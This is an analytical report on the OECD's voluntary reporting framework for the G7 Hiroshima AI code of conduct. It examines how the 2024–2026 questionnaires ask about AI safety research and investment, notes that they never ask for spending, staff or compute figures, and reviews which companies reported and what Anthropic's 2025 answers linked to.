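# Safety research and investment in the OECD reports on the Hiroshima AI code of conduct

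## The Hiroshima code and the OECD reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced AI that the G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, began in 2023. Its main product for companies is a voluntary code of conduct. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has run a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code. One section covers research and investment in AI safety. The OECD (2026) calls the questionnaire the only global framework of its kind, so it is a natural source on what AI companies put into safety. The answers depend a good deal on how the OECD collects and publishes them.

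### From a summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October 2023 they issued guiding principles and the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Code of Conduct). In December the G7's digital ministers added a version of the principles for all AI actors and combined the texts into one policy framework.

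The Code of Conduct lists 11 actions. The advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) summarises them in its timeline, *Hiroshima AI Process*: identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after deployment, report publicly, share information, set up governance, secure the systems, mark the provenance of content, do safety research, apply AI to global challenges, support technical standards, and put safeguards on input data. The actions are voluntary, and the Code came with no way to track which organisations took which actions.

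The ministers took that up under Italy's presidency. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, they promised to develop tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily, and called on the OECD to work out how. G7 leaders repeated the commitment at their Apulia summit in June.

The OECD drafted the questions with experts from business, universities, research institutes and civil society. A task force of 17 organisations informed the design. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the task force's members, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the non-profit SaferAI and a French and a German research institute. Several of these companies later filled in the form they had helped design.

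According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries then tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, though the G7 ministers' statement that October gives 19 July as the start. The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September and spent the rest of the year on revisions. It compared the draft with other reporting schemes to cut duplication, designed an online form, and created a brand for participating organisations. The G7 settled the final text on 26 December 2024, according to the *News & Updates* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

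This first public version, the 2025 questionnaire, had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and drew 19 reports by the end of April 2025. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, organisations that had gone through the questionnaire then asked for structured response options, clearer guidance and separate modules for different kinds of company. At a meeting in Montréal in December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

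Version 2.0 of the questionnaire came out on 28 May 2026 at an event in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It mixes checkboxes with open questions, asks respondents whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy systems, and marks which questions suit each role. The OECD (2026) wants the new version to bring in small and medium enterprises in particular. That is a sensible aim for a transparency scheme, but it shifts the framework towards firms that use other companies' models and have little safety research of their own to report.

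### How a report is made and published

Any organisation may submit a report if it is based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body), or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The organisation fills in an online form. It can circulate a Word copy internally to gather answers, but only the online version counts.

The form has seven sections. Section 1 covers how the organisation finds and assesses risks, and Section 2 how it manages them and keeps its information secure. Section 3 deals with public reporting on advanced AI systems, Section 4 with governance and incidents, and Section 5 with the provenance of content. Section 6, the one relevant to safety spending, covers research and investment in AI safety and in reducing risks to society. Section 7 is about human and global interests.

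The OECD estimates in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that completing the framework takes about three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can find the information and coordinate internally. That is roughly half an hour for each of the seven sections. A company could paste in text about existing policies and programmes in that time, but probably couldn't work out for the first time how many people or how much computing power it devotes to safety.

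The organisation must attest that everything in the report is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge when submitted. The rules do not mention a signature or an outside auditor. The organisation must also answer every question and complete the form again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for a supplementary submission in between. In its announcement of version 2.0, however, the OECD only "invited" organisations to update annually.

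The OECD publishes each report in full on its website, under the reporting organisation's name. Because the reports are public, it bars confidential content. In a disclaimer from early 2026, the OECD told organisations that they "should not include" confidential or proprietary data. The disclaimer above the current register changes this to "must not" and adds personal and otherwise sensitive information.

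This rule matters more for safety investment than for most of the questionnaire. A company can describe a red team (staff who attack their own systems to find weaknesses) without revealing anything sensitive, but a firm in a competitive market may well treat its safety headcount, budget or share of computing power as proprietary. The rule doesn't forbid such figures, since each company decides what it regards as confidential, but it gives a company that would rather not publish them a respectable reason to leave them out.

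An organisation that commits to the Code of Conduct and submits a report appears under the HAIP Brand, a page on the OECD's site with participants' names, logos and reports. The OECD says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD Secretariat verifies three things about a submission:

- the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction;
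- it has answered all the questions;
- supporting materials, such as links, are accessible.

The rules state that the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Above the register, the OECD says more broadly that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions prior to publication". The company alone is responsible for the accuracy of its submission.

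Even the three checks are less strict than they look. A company can satisfy the second without disclosing anything, because "not applicable" counts as an answer. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study published after the first reporting round, found that several organisations had marked multiple questions that way. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services firm, did so for whole sections because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. That is a fair answer, but the check cannot distinguish it from an evasive one.

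The third check has a different weakness. A link that works on the day of submission may lead to a different text a year later, or to nothing. Bogen and colleagues raise this problem. A third of the 24 reports they read made extensive use of links to outside pages, and some organisations used links in place of an answer. Where a company's account of its safety research is on a linked page, the OECD has published only the link and has not preserved the account.

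The OECD does have some power to act afterwards. It may request supporting information that stays out of public view, and it may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page on any of four grounds:

- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for a supplementary submission;
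- it has acted in a way that is out of line with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last ground concerns whether a report is true. Since the Secretariat does not examine the substance of reports when they come in, someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or a regulator, would presumably have to discover the error first. The report would also need to contain a statement definite enough to be wrong. If a company reports that it spends a fifth of its research computing on safety, someone may one day show that it spent a tenth, but a reported strong commitment to safety research is too vague to disprove in this way. The penalty is mild in any case, since the rules provide for removal from the Brand page but do not mention withdrawing the report.

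### Who has reported

A copy of the OECD's register from 30 November 2026 lists 60 reports, 25 with publication dates in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Of the 35, 31 are dated 2 October 2026, although the OECD assigns them to reporting periods in the second or third quarter. The publication date is therefore a poor guide to when a company wrote its answers.

In both 2025 and 2026, one American row has no organisation name. The 2025 row is Google's. It has the same publication date (18 April 2025) and period (Q2 2025) as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), and the OECD named Google among its first 19 reporters. The 2026 row is probably Google's too, though the evidence is only circumstantial. No other 2026 row belongs to Google, and the OECD's table of organisations that pledged in May 2026 to report has an empty cell between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would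 fall alphabetically.

For the developers of large AI models, and the two cloud companies that also build them, the record looks like this:

| Company | 2025 report | 2026 report | Public pledge to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April | Q2, published 2 October | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | 15 April | Q3, published 2 October | February 2025, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | 15 April | Q3, published 2 October | February 2025, May 2026 |
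| Google | 18 April | Probably the nameless row: Q2, published 2 October | February 2025, probably May 2026 |
| Amazon | 31 October | None | February 2025, May 2026 |
| Cohere | None | Q3, published 2 October | May 2026 |
| Mistral AI | None | None | May 2026 |
| Meta | None | None | None |
| xAI | None | None | None |

The absence of Meta and Mistral is more surprising, since both sat on the task force that informed the questionnaire. Mistral, the French model developer, then pledged in May 2026 to report but had not done so six months later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not on the task force or any list of pledges. No Chinese organisation appears in the register in either year. The reports can therefore provide information about safety investment at only some of the leading developers.

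Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that pledged to take part at the launch in February 2025, and all 13 had submitted first-round reports by the end of that year, Amazon last. The second round has been slower. Of the 55 organisations named in the OECD's May 2026 table, about 20 had a 2026 report in the register by 30 November (matched by name, treating Malt Community as the table's "One Malt"). Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, were among those still missing. The OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis, and the 1 September 2026 date it gave with the new version only determined which reports would feed into its next analytical review. But these three had all reported in 2025, and by 30 November each had exceeded the 12 months that the rules allow between reports.

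The mix of countries has changed too. Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025 and American ones filed seven. Canada and Germany had two apiece, and five other countries had a single report each. No French organisation reported that year. In 2026 France led with ten, ahead of Japan with eight and the United States with seven. France held the G7 presidency that year and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, which probably explains most of the jump. The French newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelancer marketplace Malt, and none of the ten is a leading model developer.

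In the first round, 18 of the first 24 organizations to report had 250 or more employees. Their reports varied widely in length. In the table of submissions by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report is 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10.

Sixteen organisations reported in both years, if the unnamed 2026 row is Google's. The other nine reporters from 2025 (ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake) had no 2026 report in the register by 30 November 2026. By then, each had gone more than 12 months without publishing a report (ABEJA had passed that limit by 12 days), so the OECD could have removed all nine from the Brand page under the yearly rule. Their 2025 reports were still in the register.

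## What the questionnaires ask about safety research and investment

The OECD based Section 6 on the passages about research in several of the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The main one is Action 8, which calls on organisations to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" and to prioritise investment in measures that reduce them. The OECD wrote questions based on Action 8 in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It changed the wording considerably each time, but did not ask in any version how much a company puts into safety research.

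### What the Code commits companies to

Under Action 8, organisations "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on AI safety, security and trustworthiness. The G7 says this research should cover topics such as democratic values, human rights, children and vulnerable groups, privacy, intellectual property, bias and disinformation. Organisations also commit to invest in tools that reduce risks, and to manage the risks of their systems, including effects on the environment and climate. The G7 only encourages them to share the results.

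Judging whether a company prioritises safety, as Action 8 describes, requires knowing both what it puts into safety and what it puts into everything else. A company with 50 safety researchers could fairly claim to prioritise safety if it employed 100 researchers in all, but would struggle to make that claim if it employed 5,000. The G7 did not set a proportion or name the activities that safety research should come ahead of, so nobody can hold a company to a specific figure.

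The commitment is also loose in scope, because the Code does not define safety research. Action 1 lists severe dangers, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. Action 8 includes none of these among its examples, although its general wording is broad enough to cover them. Research on keeping copyrighted text out of a chatbot's answers therefore counts under Action 8, as does research on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

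Actions 1 and 7 also have research clauses that matter for Section 6. At the end of Action 1, the G7 writes that organisations "should also endeavor to advance research and investment" on a list of areas, which is softer than the commitment in Action 8. In Action 7, on ways to identify AI-generated content, it asks them to collaborate and invest in research "as appropriate".

Action 6 also mentions investment, but in security controls, such as those that protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The OECD covers these controls in Section 2 of the form, so a company that spends heavily on protecting its models may have no reason to mention it in the section on safety investment.

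### The 2024 pilot

The OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024), a form that 20 organisations tested in the summer of 2024, follows the Code action by action, with the relevant passage of the Code above each group of questions.

Under Action 1, the OECD asked whether the organisation advanced research and investment related to "any of the following", and listed the areas from the Code. Respondents answered yes or no, and the word "any" meant that a company with a project in only one area could truthfully answer yes. A box below invited those who answered yes to elaborate. Unlike the follow-up boxes on risk management and staff training, it had no asterisk, the usual sign of a required answer, so a yes without elaboration was apparently enough.

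Action 7 had an open question on how the organisation collaborated on and invested in research on content provenance, meaning where content comes from and whether an AI system made it.

The Action 8 part began with another yes-or-no question, on whether the organisation took part in projects, collaborations and investments in safety research. Anyone who chose yes then ticked topics and could comment on each. The OECD took the six topics from the examples in Action 8:

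- democratic values and human rights;
- children and vulnerable groups;
- intellectual property rights;
- privacy;
- harmful bias;
- misinformation, disinformation and the manipulation of information.

A seventh box was labelled "Other". A team that worked on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) or tested models for knowledge useful in weapons would have had to report its work there. That is odd for a question about AI safety, and it happened because the question followed the Code's examples so closely.

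The OECD also asked how organisations shared research on reducing risks, and what research or investment they were pursuing to "maximize socio-economic and environmental benefits from AI". The question about benefits does not fit Action 8 well, because the corresponding sentence there is about managing risks so that people can enjoy the benefits. Organisations could also add links at the end, for example to an overview of research publications.

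None of these questions asked for a number. The OECD collected the pilot answers solely to improve the form, but it still told organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information because information about model development can be sensitive. This rule, which gives companies a reason to withhold safety budgets, therefore predates the public register.

### The 2025 questionnaire: four open questions

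For the first public version, the OECD grouped the questions by theme and removed the passages from the Code. In the Word copy, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the heading of Section 6 cites the relevant actions only by number (1, 7 and 8). Four questions follow, with an empty box under each.

**Question 6a** comes from Action 1. The OECD asks, "How does your organization advance research and investment related to the following", and then lists the same areas as in the pilot. The pilot used "does" instead of "how", so a respondent could choose yes and stop. The new question required a written answer, but a description of a team, a list of papers or a paragraph of principles would be enough. The list of areas uses "and/or", so the company could also choose which of them to discuss.

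**Question 6b** comes from Action 7 and concerns research on content authentication and provenance. A company might describe work on watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect in an image or text. Such work can help people recognise fakes, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous in other ways, so answers to 6b give only limited information about severe risks.

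**Question 6c** is the closest to Action 8. The OECD asks whether the organisation takes part in projects, collaborations and investments in research that support AI safety, security and trustworthiness, "as well as risk evaluation and mitigation tools". It is worded as a yes-or-no question, but a note in brackets marks it as an open field. It also overlaps with 6a, because a company that works with a university on making models more robust could report the project under either question or both. The natural reading is that in-house research belongs in 6a and joint work in 6c, but the form has no instruction on this. Anyone counting the projects in a report has to check that the company has not described the same one twice.

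**Question 6d** asks what research or investment the organisation is pursuing to "minimize socio-economic and/or environmental risks from AI". This corrects the pilot's emphasis on benefits and lets organisations report a very different kind of spending. For example, a company could report buying more efficient cooling for its data centres, which reduces both its environmental impact and its electricity bill.

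Two related questions are in other sections. In question 4g, the OECD asks how organisations share research and best practices on managing risk. The Code includes this sharing in Action 8. The pilot's question about socio-economic and environmental benefits became 7a, in the section on human and global interests.

A respondent who reads only the form, without the passages from the Code, never sees the word "prioritize" applied to safety research. The four questions use the verbs "advance", "collaborate", "invest", "participate" and "pursue". A company can therefore answer every question in Section 6 fully without saying whether it gives safety research any priority over its other work. The OECD kept "prioritize" in Section 7, which asks whether the organisation prioritises AI projects that support the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

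### The 2026 questionnaire: checkboxes and an optional description

Section 6 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is shorter than in the earlier version, with two main questions and a follow-up to each. The OECD moved some of the old material to other sections and merged the rest.

| Subject | 2024 pilot | 2025 questionnaire | 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
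| Research and investment in listed areas | Yes or no, optional box | 6a, open | 28, checkboxes; 28.A, description |
| Joint projects and investments in safety research | Yes or no, then topics to tick | 6c, open | No separate question; an example in 28.A |
| Research on content provenance | Open | 6b, open | 27.C, yes or no; 27.D, description (both in Section 5) |
| Socio-economic and environmental risks | No question | 6d, open | 29, checkboxes; 29A, examples |
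| Socio-economic and environmental benefits | Open | 7a, open | No separate question; 29 covers part of it |
| Sharing research on risk | Open | 4g, open | 24, yes or no; 24.A, description |

The OECD asks in question 28 whether the organisation advances research and investment in certain areas, and the respondent ticks all that apply. The options are eight named areas, "Other" and "Not applicable", with no box for "No" or "None". In some other questions, such as question 24, respondents can choose between "No" and "Not applicable". A developer that did no safety research would presumably have to tick "Not applicable" in question 28, as would a firm that has no models to study.

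The questionnaires set no threshold for ticking a box. An organization could truthfully tick "Security" if one engineer spent a month testing a chatbot for security flaws, and a laboratory with hundreds of security researchers would tick the same box.

Any detail a company gives goes into 28.A, where the OECD asks for "key research or investment initiatives" and gives as examples dedicated safety teams, funding for research programmes, contributions to open-source safety tools, publications and partnerships. It also invites companies to say whether they make the results public, share them with partners or keep them private. This prompt is better than any in the 2025 version because a respondent who follows the examples will probably write something more concrete than 6a required.

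A weakness of the 2026 form is that follow-up 28.A appears to be optional. The form marks required questions with an asterisk, and question 28 has one, but neither follow-up in Section 6 does. The follow-ups in Section 4, on matters such as staff training and incident records, do have asterisks. *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, also from the OECD, likewise describes yes-or-no questions with "optional open text fields for further explanation". However, the OECD also requires organisations to answer all questions, and the Secretariat checks that they do.

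The two are consistent if "all questions" means all the required ones. In that case, a company could tick "Safety", leave 28.A empty and still have a complete Section 6. In 2025 the boxes had no asterisks, and the rule applied to all of them.

Question 28, like most questions in the form, has a field labelled "Tools used / Metrics used". This field is for tools and metrics from the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI, not for budgets. Organisations use these tools and metrics to assess AI systems.

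Question 29 replaces 6d, which asked about research to minimise risks. The new question covers research or investment related to socio-economic or environmental "considerations". Its socio-economic examples are AI adoption and productivity, workforce transitions, skills and access to AI tools. A company that pays for a study of how to get more customers to use AI could tick this box. In 2025, the same study would have fitted 7a, the question about benefits, much better than 6d. Merging the two questions gives respondents one fewer to answer, but readers can no longer tell from the ticked box whether the company studies the harm AI may do to workers or promotes its products.

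The provenance questions have become conditional. In question 27.C, the OECD asks about research on content authentication only "if yes", which seems to mean only if the organisation already uses labels, watermarks or similar mechanisms. A company that researches watermarks but has not yet put one into a product has no obvious place to report that research except under "Other" in question 28.

The OECD recommends that model and application developers answer question 28, and that both groups and deployers, the firms that put AI systems to use, answer question 29. Other organisations may answer question 28 if it is relevant to them.

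### How the list of areas changed

The pilot and the 2025 questionnaire used nearly the same list of areas as Action 1 of the Code. In the pilot, the OECD dropped "against misuse" from the G7's wording about making systems robust and trustworthy. It rewrote the list for 2026. The table pairs each old area with the nearest new one, which involves some judgement because the OECD has not published a pairing.

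| Code (Action 1), 2024 pilot, question 6a in 2025 | Question 28 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security | Security |
| Safety | Safety |
| Bias and disinformation | Data quality and representativeness; Information integrity |
| Fairness | No box |
| Explainability and interpretability | Explainability or interpretability |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Robustness | Robustness or reliability |
| Trustworthiness | No box |
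| Not on the list | System performance and outcomes |

The list no longer includes "bias and disinformation" or "fairness." The category "data quality and representativeness" covers one cause of bias, training data that leaves out some groups of people. A model can also treat people unfairly for reasons unrelated to its data, for example because a company uses it for a decision it is unsuited to, and research on that has no separate box. "Information integrity" is a broader and more neutral phrase than "disinformation."

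The OECD changed more than the list of research areas. The 2026 form does not contain the words "bias" or "disinformation", whereas in 2025 the OECD also asked about "harmful bias" in its questions on training data and published documentation. Some questions in the 2026 form still cover fairness. Question 7B is about "data quality and fairness", and question 15.A mentions "differential outcomes across user groups" among the possible subjects of a company's published evaluations. The OECD (2026) did not mention the change to the list in its launch notice for the new version.

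The addition of "system performance and outcomes" matters more for anyone who wants to learn about safety investment. The OECD's examples are accuracy and consistency. Every company that develops AI works on accuracy because customers pay for it, so almost any developer can truthfully tick this box for ordinary product research. Accuracy can also be a safety matter, especially in medicine or transport. But the questionnaire now lists this area under a heading about research to advance AI safety, even though it covers much of what an AI company does anyway.

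"Robustness or reliability" has a similar problem. In the Code, robustness meant resistance to misuse, such as attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. Reliability may mean only that a product works the same way each time.

A company that ticks several boxes in question 28 may therefore have a broad safety programme, or a research department that tries to make its product work well. Only the optional description in 28.A could show which of the two it has.

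### What the OECD does not request

In the research questions and follow-ups of all three versions, the OECD does not ask for an amount of money, a number of staff, a quantity of computing power, a share of a total, or the period the answer covers. The prompts in 28.A come closest, since "dedicated safety teams" have a size and "funding of research programs" has an amount. But a company can answer the question by mentioning the team or the funding, without giving a figure.

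The absence is more striking because "investment" or "invest" appears in all four questions of the 2025 Section 6 and in both main questions of the 2026 one. An investment ordinarily has a size, and the OECD treats it that way in other work. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, published in September 2025, presents a method the OECD developed with the European Commission for quantifying AI spending in the European Union and comparing it with that of other large economies. The OECD complained at the time that the figures in headlines and company announcements often lack transparency, consistency and independent verification. In the Hiroshima questionnaires, by contrast, "investment" seems to mean little more than "effort".

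The OECD asks about people once and about money once in the 2026 form, and neither question concerns safety research.

At the start of the questionnaire, organisations can choose to report their total number of employees in one of four bands: fewer than 10, 10 to 49, 50 to 249, and 250 or more. A software firm with 300 employees and a technology group with 200,000 therefore tick the same box.

The question about money is an optional line at the end of Section 3, on transparency. The OECD asks respondents to "estimate the total staff time and annual expenses associated with conducting compliance activities". The sentence then breaks off with the words "and include", so some text may have been lost in editing. The OECD does not define compliance activities or explain why it wants the estimate. It may want to know how heavy the burden of reporting is, particularly for small firms.

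Compliance costs do not measure safety research. Compliance is the work of meeting rules that someone else has set and showing that one has met them, such as reading new laws, writing documentation and filling in forms like this one. Research produces new knowledge or methods. A company that sells in 40 countries may spend far more on compliance than a small laboratory that works only on interpretability, even if the company has no safety researchers. Compliance costs can also rise with no change in safety, for instance when a new law requires another report.

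Compliance and research overlap in places. If a law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the company could count the testers' time as compliance, and also as research if they invent a better test in the process. So even a company that filled in the optional line would not have given readers a number they could use for Section 6.

The OECD has some good reasons not to require figures for safety research. Companies have no shared definition of it, so two budgets could include quite different things. Many of the small firms the OECD wants to attract have no research budget to report. Requiring a figure would also make the form much slower to complete, and some companies might then not report at all.

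These arguments count against a compulsory figure but are weaker against an optional one. The OECD was willing to include an optional estimate of staff time and money in the line on compliance.

### Input figures, activity descriptions and the seven fields

Because the questions leave so much to the respondent, readers need to distinguish input figures from activity descriptions, which the form does not do. An **input figure** is a number for the money, staff or computing power used, or for a share of any of these. Examples are "We spent $3 million on interpretability research last year" and "a tenth of our researchers work on safety". An **activity description** is a statement that a team, programme or partnership exists, without a number for the resources behind it, such as "We have a dedicated safety team".

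Some statements that contain numbers are still activity descriptions. A company that reports publishing 30 safety papers has given its output, but those papers could be the work of five people or of 200. An offer of up to $20,000 to anyone who finds a serious flaw in a company's model doesn't show how often the company has paid a reward. "More than 100 people work on safety" does count as an input figure, though only as a minimum, while "one of the largest safety teams in the industry" does not because it gives no number.

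The cases that follow apply the same reading grid to each company's answers. It has seven fields:

- **Money.** An amount that the company has spent, granted or pledged. A pledge is weaker evidence than spending, because the company may not have paid it yet.
- **Staff.** A number of people. Full-time equivalents are better than a plain count, since a count may include people who spend an hour a week on safety.
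- **Computing power.** A quantity of chips or of hours on them. This gets its own field because experiments on large models need a great deal of computing, so a well-staffed team without access to it may achieve little.
- **Share of a total.** A percentage or fraction, together with what it is a fraction of. A fifth of research staff and a fifth of all staff can be very different numbers.
- **Named programmes or outputs.** A team, tool, paper, fund or partnership that the company names, so that a reader can look it up.
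- **Period covered.** The year or quarter to which the answer applies. The publication date is no substitute for it.
- **Report or link.** Whether the answer is in the report itself or on a page to which the report links, and which the company may change later.

Only the fields for money, staff, computing power and share can contain input figures. The fields for named programmes and for the period show how specific an answer is, and readers also need the period to compare companies' figures. The form prompts for only two of the seven fields. The examples in 28.A encourage companies to name programmes, and the optional space for "implementation documentation" at the end of the section invites links.

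### Two invented companies

Suppose a company called Alder spends $2 billion a year on research, including $40 million on safety research. A second company, Birch, spends $20 million a year on research, including $4 million on safety research. Both develop models and have more than 250 employees.

| | Safety research | All research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 million | $2 billion | 2% |
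| Birch | $4 million | $20 million | 20% |

Alder spends ten times as much on safety as Birch, and Birch devotes ten times as large a share of its research to safety as Alder. Each company could truthfully give this answer to question 6a:

> We research the safety, security and robustness of our models. A dedicated team tests each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and studies how our models reach their answers. We publish much of this work and fund related projects at universities.

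For question 28, both organisations could tick "Security", "Safety", "Explainability or interpretability" and "Robustness or reliability". Both would probably also tick "System performance and outcomes", since both want accurate models. In 28.A they could paste the paragraph above or leave the box empty. The optional question about size doesn't distinguish them either, because both belong in the top band.

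The two reports have identical entries on the seven-field grid. The fields for money, staff, computing power, share and period are empty. The field for named programmes is also empty, because the paragraph mentions a team and university projects but does not name them. The only entry is that the answer is in the report and not behind a link. A reader of Section 6 alone could not tell which company spends $40 million, or that the companies differ.

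Alder would look far more serious about safety if each company published only the amount, and Birch would if each published only the share. The amount is more useful for judging how much safety research the industry produces, since $40 million pays for more research than $4 million, while the share is more useful for judging whether a company prioritises safety, in the wording of Action 8. With both numbers, a reader can also work out the total, which is $20 million if $4 million is 20% of it.

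The same problem arises when a single company reports twice. Suppose that Alder cuts its safety research to $10 million the next year and raises its total research spending to $2.5 billion, so the safety share falls from 2% to 0.4%. If the team still exists, still tests each model and still funds a few university projects, every sentence of the paragraph remains true and every box that Alder ticked still applies. Alder could submit an identical Section 6, and the OECD's yearly reporting cycle would not reveal the cut.

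In practice the two answers might differ in length. Alder has more money to start programmes, so it has more of them to name, and a reader who counted named programmes would probably rank it first. The count would be a rough guide to scale but not to priority, and it would also depend on how thoroughly the person filling in the form had answered.

The checkboxes do not solve this either, since they were meant for a different kind of comparison. *Inside AI risk management* (2026), an OECD blog post by three of its staff, says that the combination of ticked boxes and free text lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. For example, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. A similar count for question 28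 would show how many organisations do safety research. Alder and Birch would each add one to the total, and so would a start-up where one person spends an afternoon a week on it.

Neither questionnaire prevents a company from volunteering more information. Alder would only have to decide that the amount, the total and the year were not confidential. It could then add them to its answer in a dozen words, and a reader could fill in three of the empty fields.

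## What Anthropic answered

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed the shortest first-round report of the five large American developers. The OECD's questions take up much of its ten pages. In 36 of its 39 answers, Anthropic (2025) sent readers to its Transparency Hub, a part of its website where it describes how it meets its voluntary commitments. The other three answers are only "Yes" to a question about incident reports, a short paragraph on staff training, and a longer one on how users learn that they are talking to an AI system.

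The OECD's site gives 15 April 2025 as the publication date, while a PDF copy gives 22 April. The answers are the same in both.

### Four answers by link

All four answers in Section 6 consist of one sentence that begins "Please see" and names parts of the Hub.

| Question | Subject | Parts of the Hub that Anthropic named |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Research and investment in the listed areas | Five parts: Risk Identification; Internal and External Risk Assessments; the part on technical standards; Public Report on AI Systems; Public Benefit Research and Support |
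| 6b | Research on content provenance | Transparency of AI Generation |
| 6c | Joint projects and investments in safety research | Risk Assessment and Mitigation |
| 6d | Socio-economic and environmental risks | Public Benefit Research and Support; Economic Impact Research |

The links all lead to the top of the same long page, so the reader has to find the right part. Anthropic left the optional comments box under Section 6 empty, as it did in every other section.

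Anthropic named the same two parts of the Hub in answer to question 6d, on research to minimise risks, and question 7a, on research to maximise benefits. A reader who wants only the research on harms has to separate it from the research on benefits.

The closest thing to a statement about safety research in the report's own text is in Section 4, on governance, where Anthropic says it builds frontier models (the most capable ones) both to conduct "empirical safety research" and to deploy commercial products. The section doesn't give an amount for safety investment. Safety's share of Anthropic's investment would be hard to state, because if the company trains a model partly to study its safety, someone has to decide how much of the training cost counts as safety investment. Depending on that decision, the share could be anywhere from a few percent to a very large fraction.

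### What the Hub contained

Anthropic (2025) last updated the closest dated copy of the Hub on 28 August 2025, more than four months after filing the report. The copy is good evidence of what readers would have found that summer, but weaker evidence of what they would have found in April.

For question 6a, the most relevant of the five parts is "Internal and External Risk Assessments". Anthropic lists nine techniques there, including threat modelling, red teaming and testing before release. It says it "may employ" these techniques, which does not confirm that it uses all of them. One is research on emergent risks, such as AI systems that do AI research on their own. Anthropic shares some of this work on the blogs of its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science Team. It also names outside bodies that have tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for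 AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Under "Public Report on AI Systems", Anthropic covers its whole research programme in one sentence, writing that it regularly publishes research on safety, interpretability, societal impacts, alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and frontier red teaming. The other items listed there are mostly documentation, such as model reports, the usage policy and user guides.

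"Risk Identification" covers policy more than research. Anthropic describes the capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which models with more dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards. In the part on technical standards, it mentions work with the US standards agency NIST and with industry groups, and an initiative to fund evaluations by other organisations. It does not give the amount of funding.

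Anthropic begins "Public Benefit Research and Support" with its customers, mentioning a tutoring company, the drug maker Pfizer, and BrainBox AI, whose technology had helped building operators cut energy costs by up to 25%. That percentage is a customer's result, not a measure of Anthropic's resources. Anthropic then lists free Claude credits for researchers, a contribution to Carnegie Mellon University for work on energy and cybersecurity training, and studies of election integrity, discriminatory outputs and the emotional effects of AI. It gives no amount for the credits or the contribution.

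Elsewhere on the page, in its list of cybersecurity practices, Anthropic wrote that it researches ways to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This is research on robustness, one of the areas in question 6a, but Anthropic did not name that part of the Hub in its answer.

The answer to 6b referred readers to a single short paragraph outside the report. In it, Anthropic pointed out that Claude produced text, not images, and that developers mostly apply watermarks to images. It added that it was continuing to work with industry and academia to keep up with developments. This is a reasonable explanation for having little to report, and it was short enough to include in the report itself.

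For question 6c, Anthropic named an entire five-part division of the Hub. The part closest to the question is "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", where the company describes itself as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. It also writes that it partners with academic researchers and "may fund third-party evaluations". This wording on funding is vaguer than in the passage on standards, where Anthropic describes a funding initiative as under way.

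"Economic Impact Research" was the only part Anthropic named that gave a sum of money for research. It said the company would offer grants of $10,000 to $50,000 through its Economic Futures Program for studies of AI's economic effects. It did not give the number of grants, so the total cannot be worked out from it. The sum was probably not in the Hub when Anthropic filed its report, because the company launched the programme in June 2025, two months later.

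No part of the answer covered research on the environmental risks of Anthropic's own models, which question 6d also asks about. The energy savings at BrainBox AI's customers and the work at Carnegie Mellon concern possible benefits of AI.

### The seven fields

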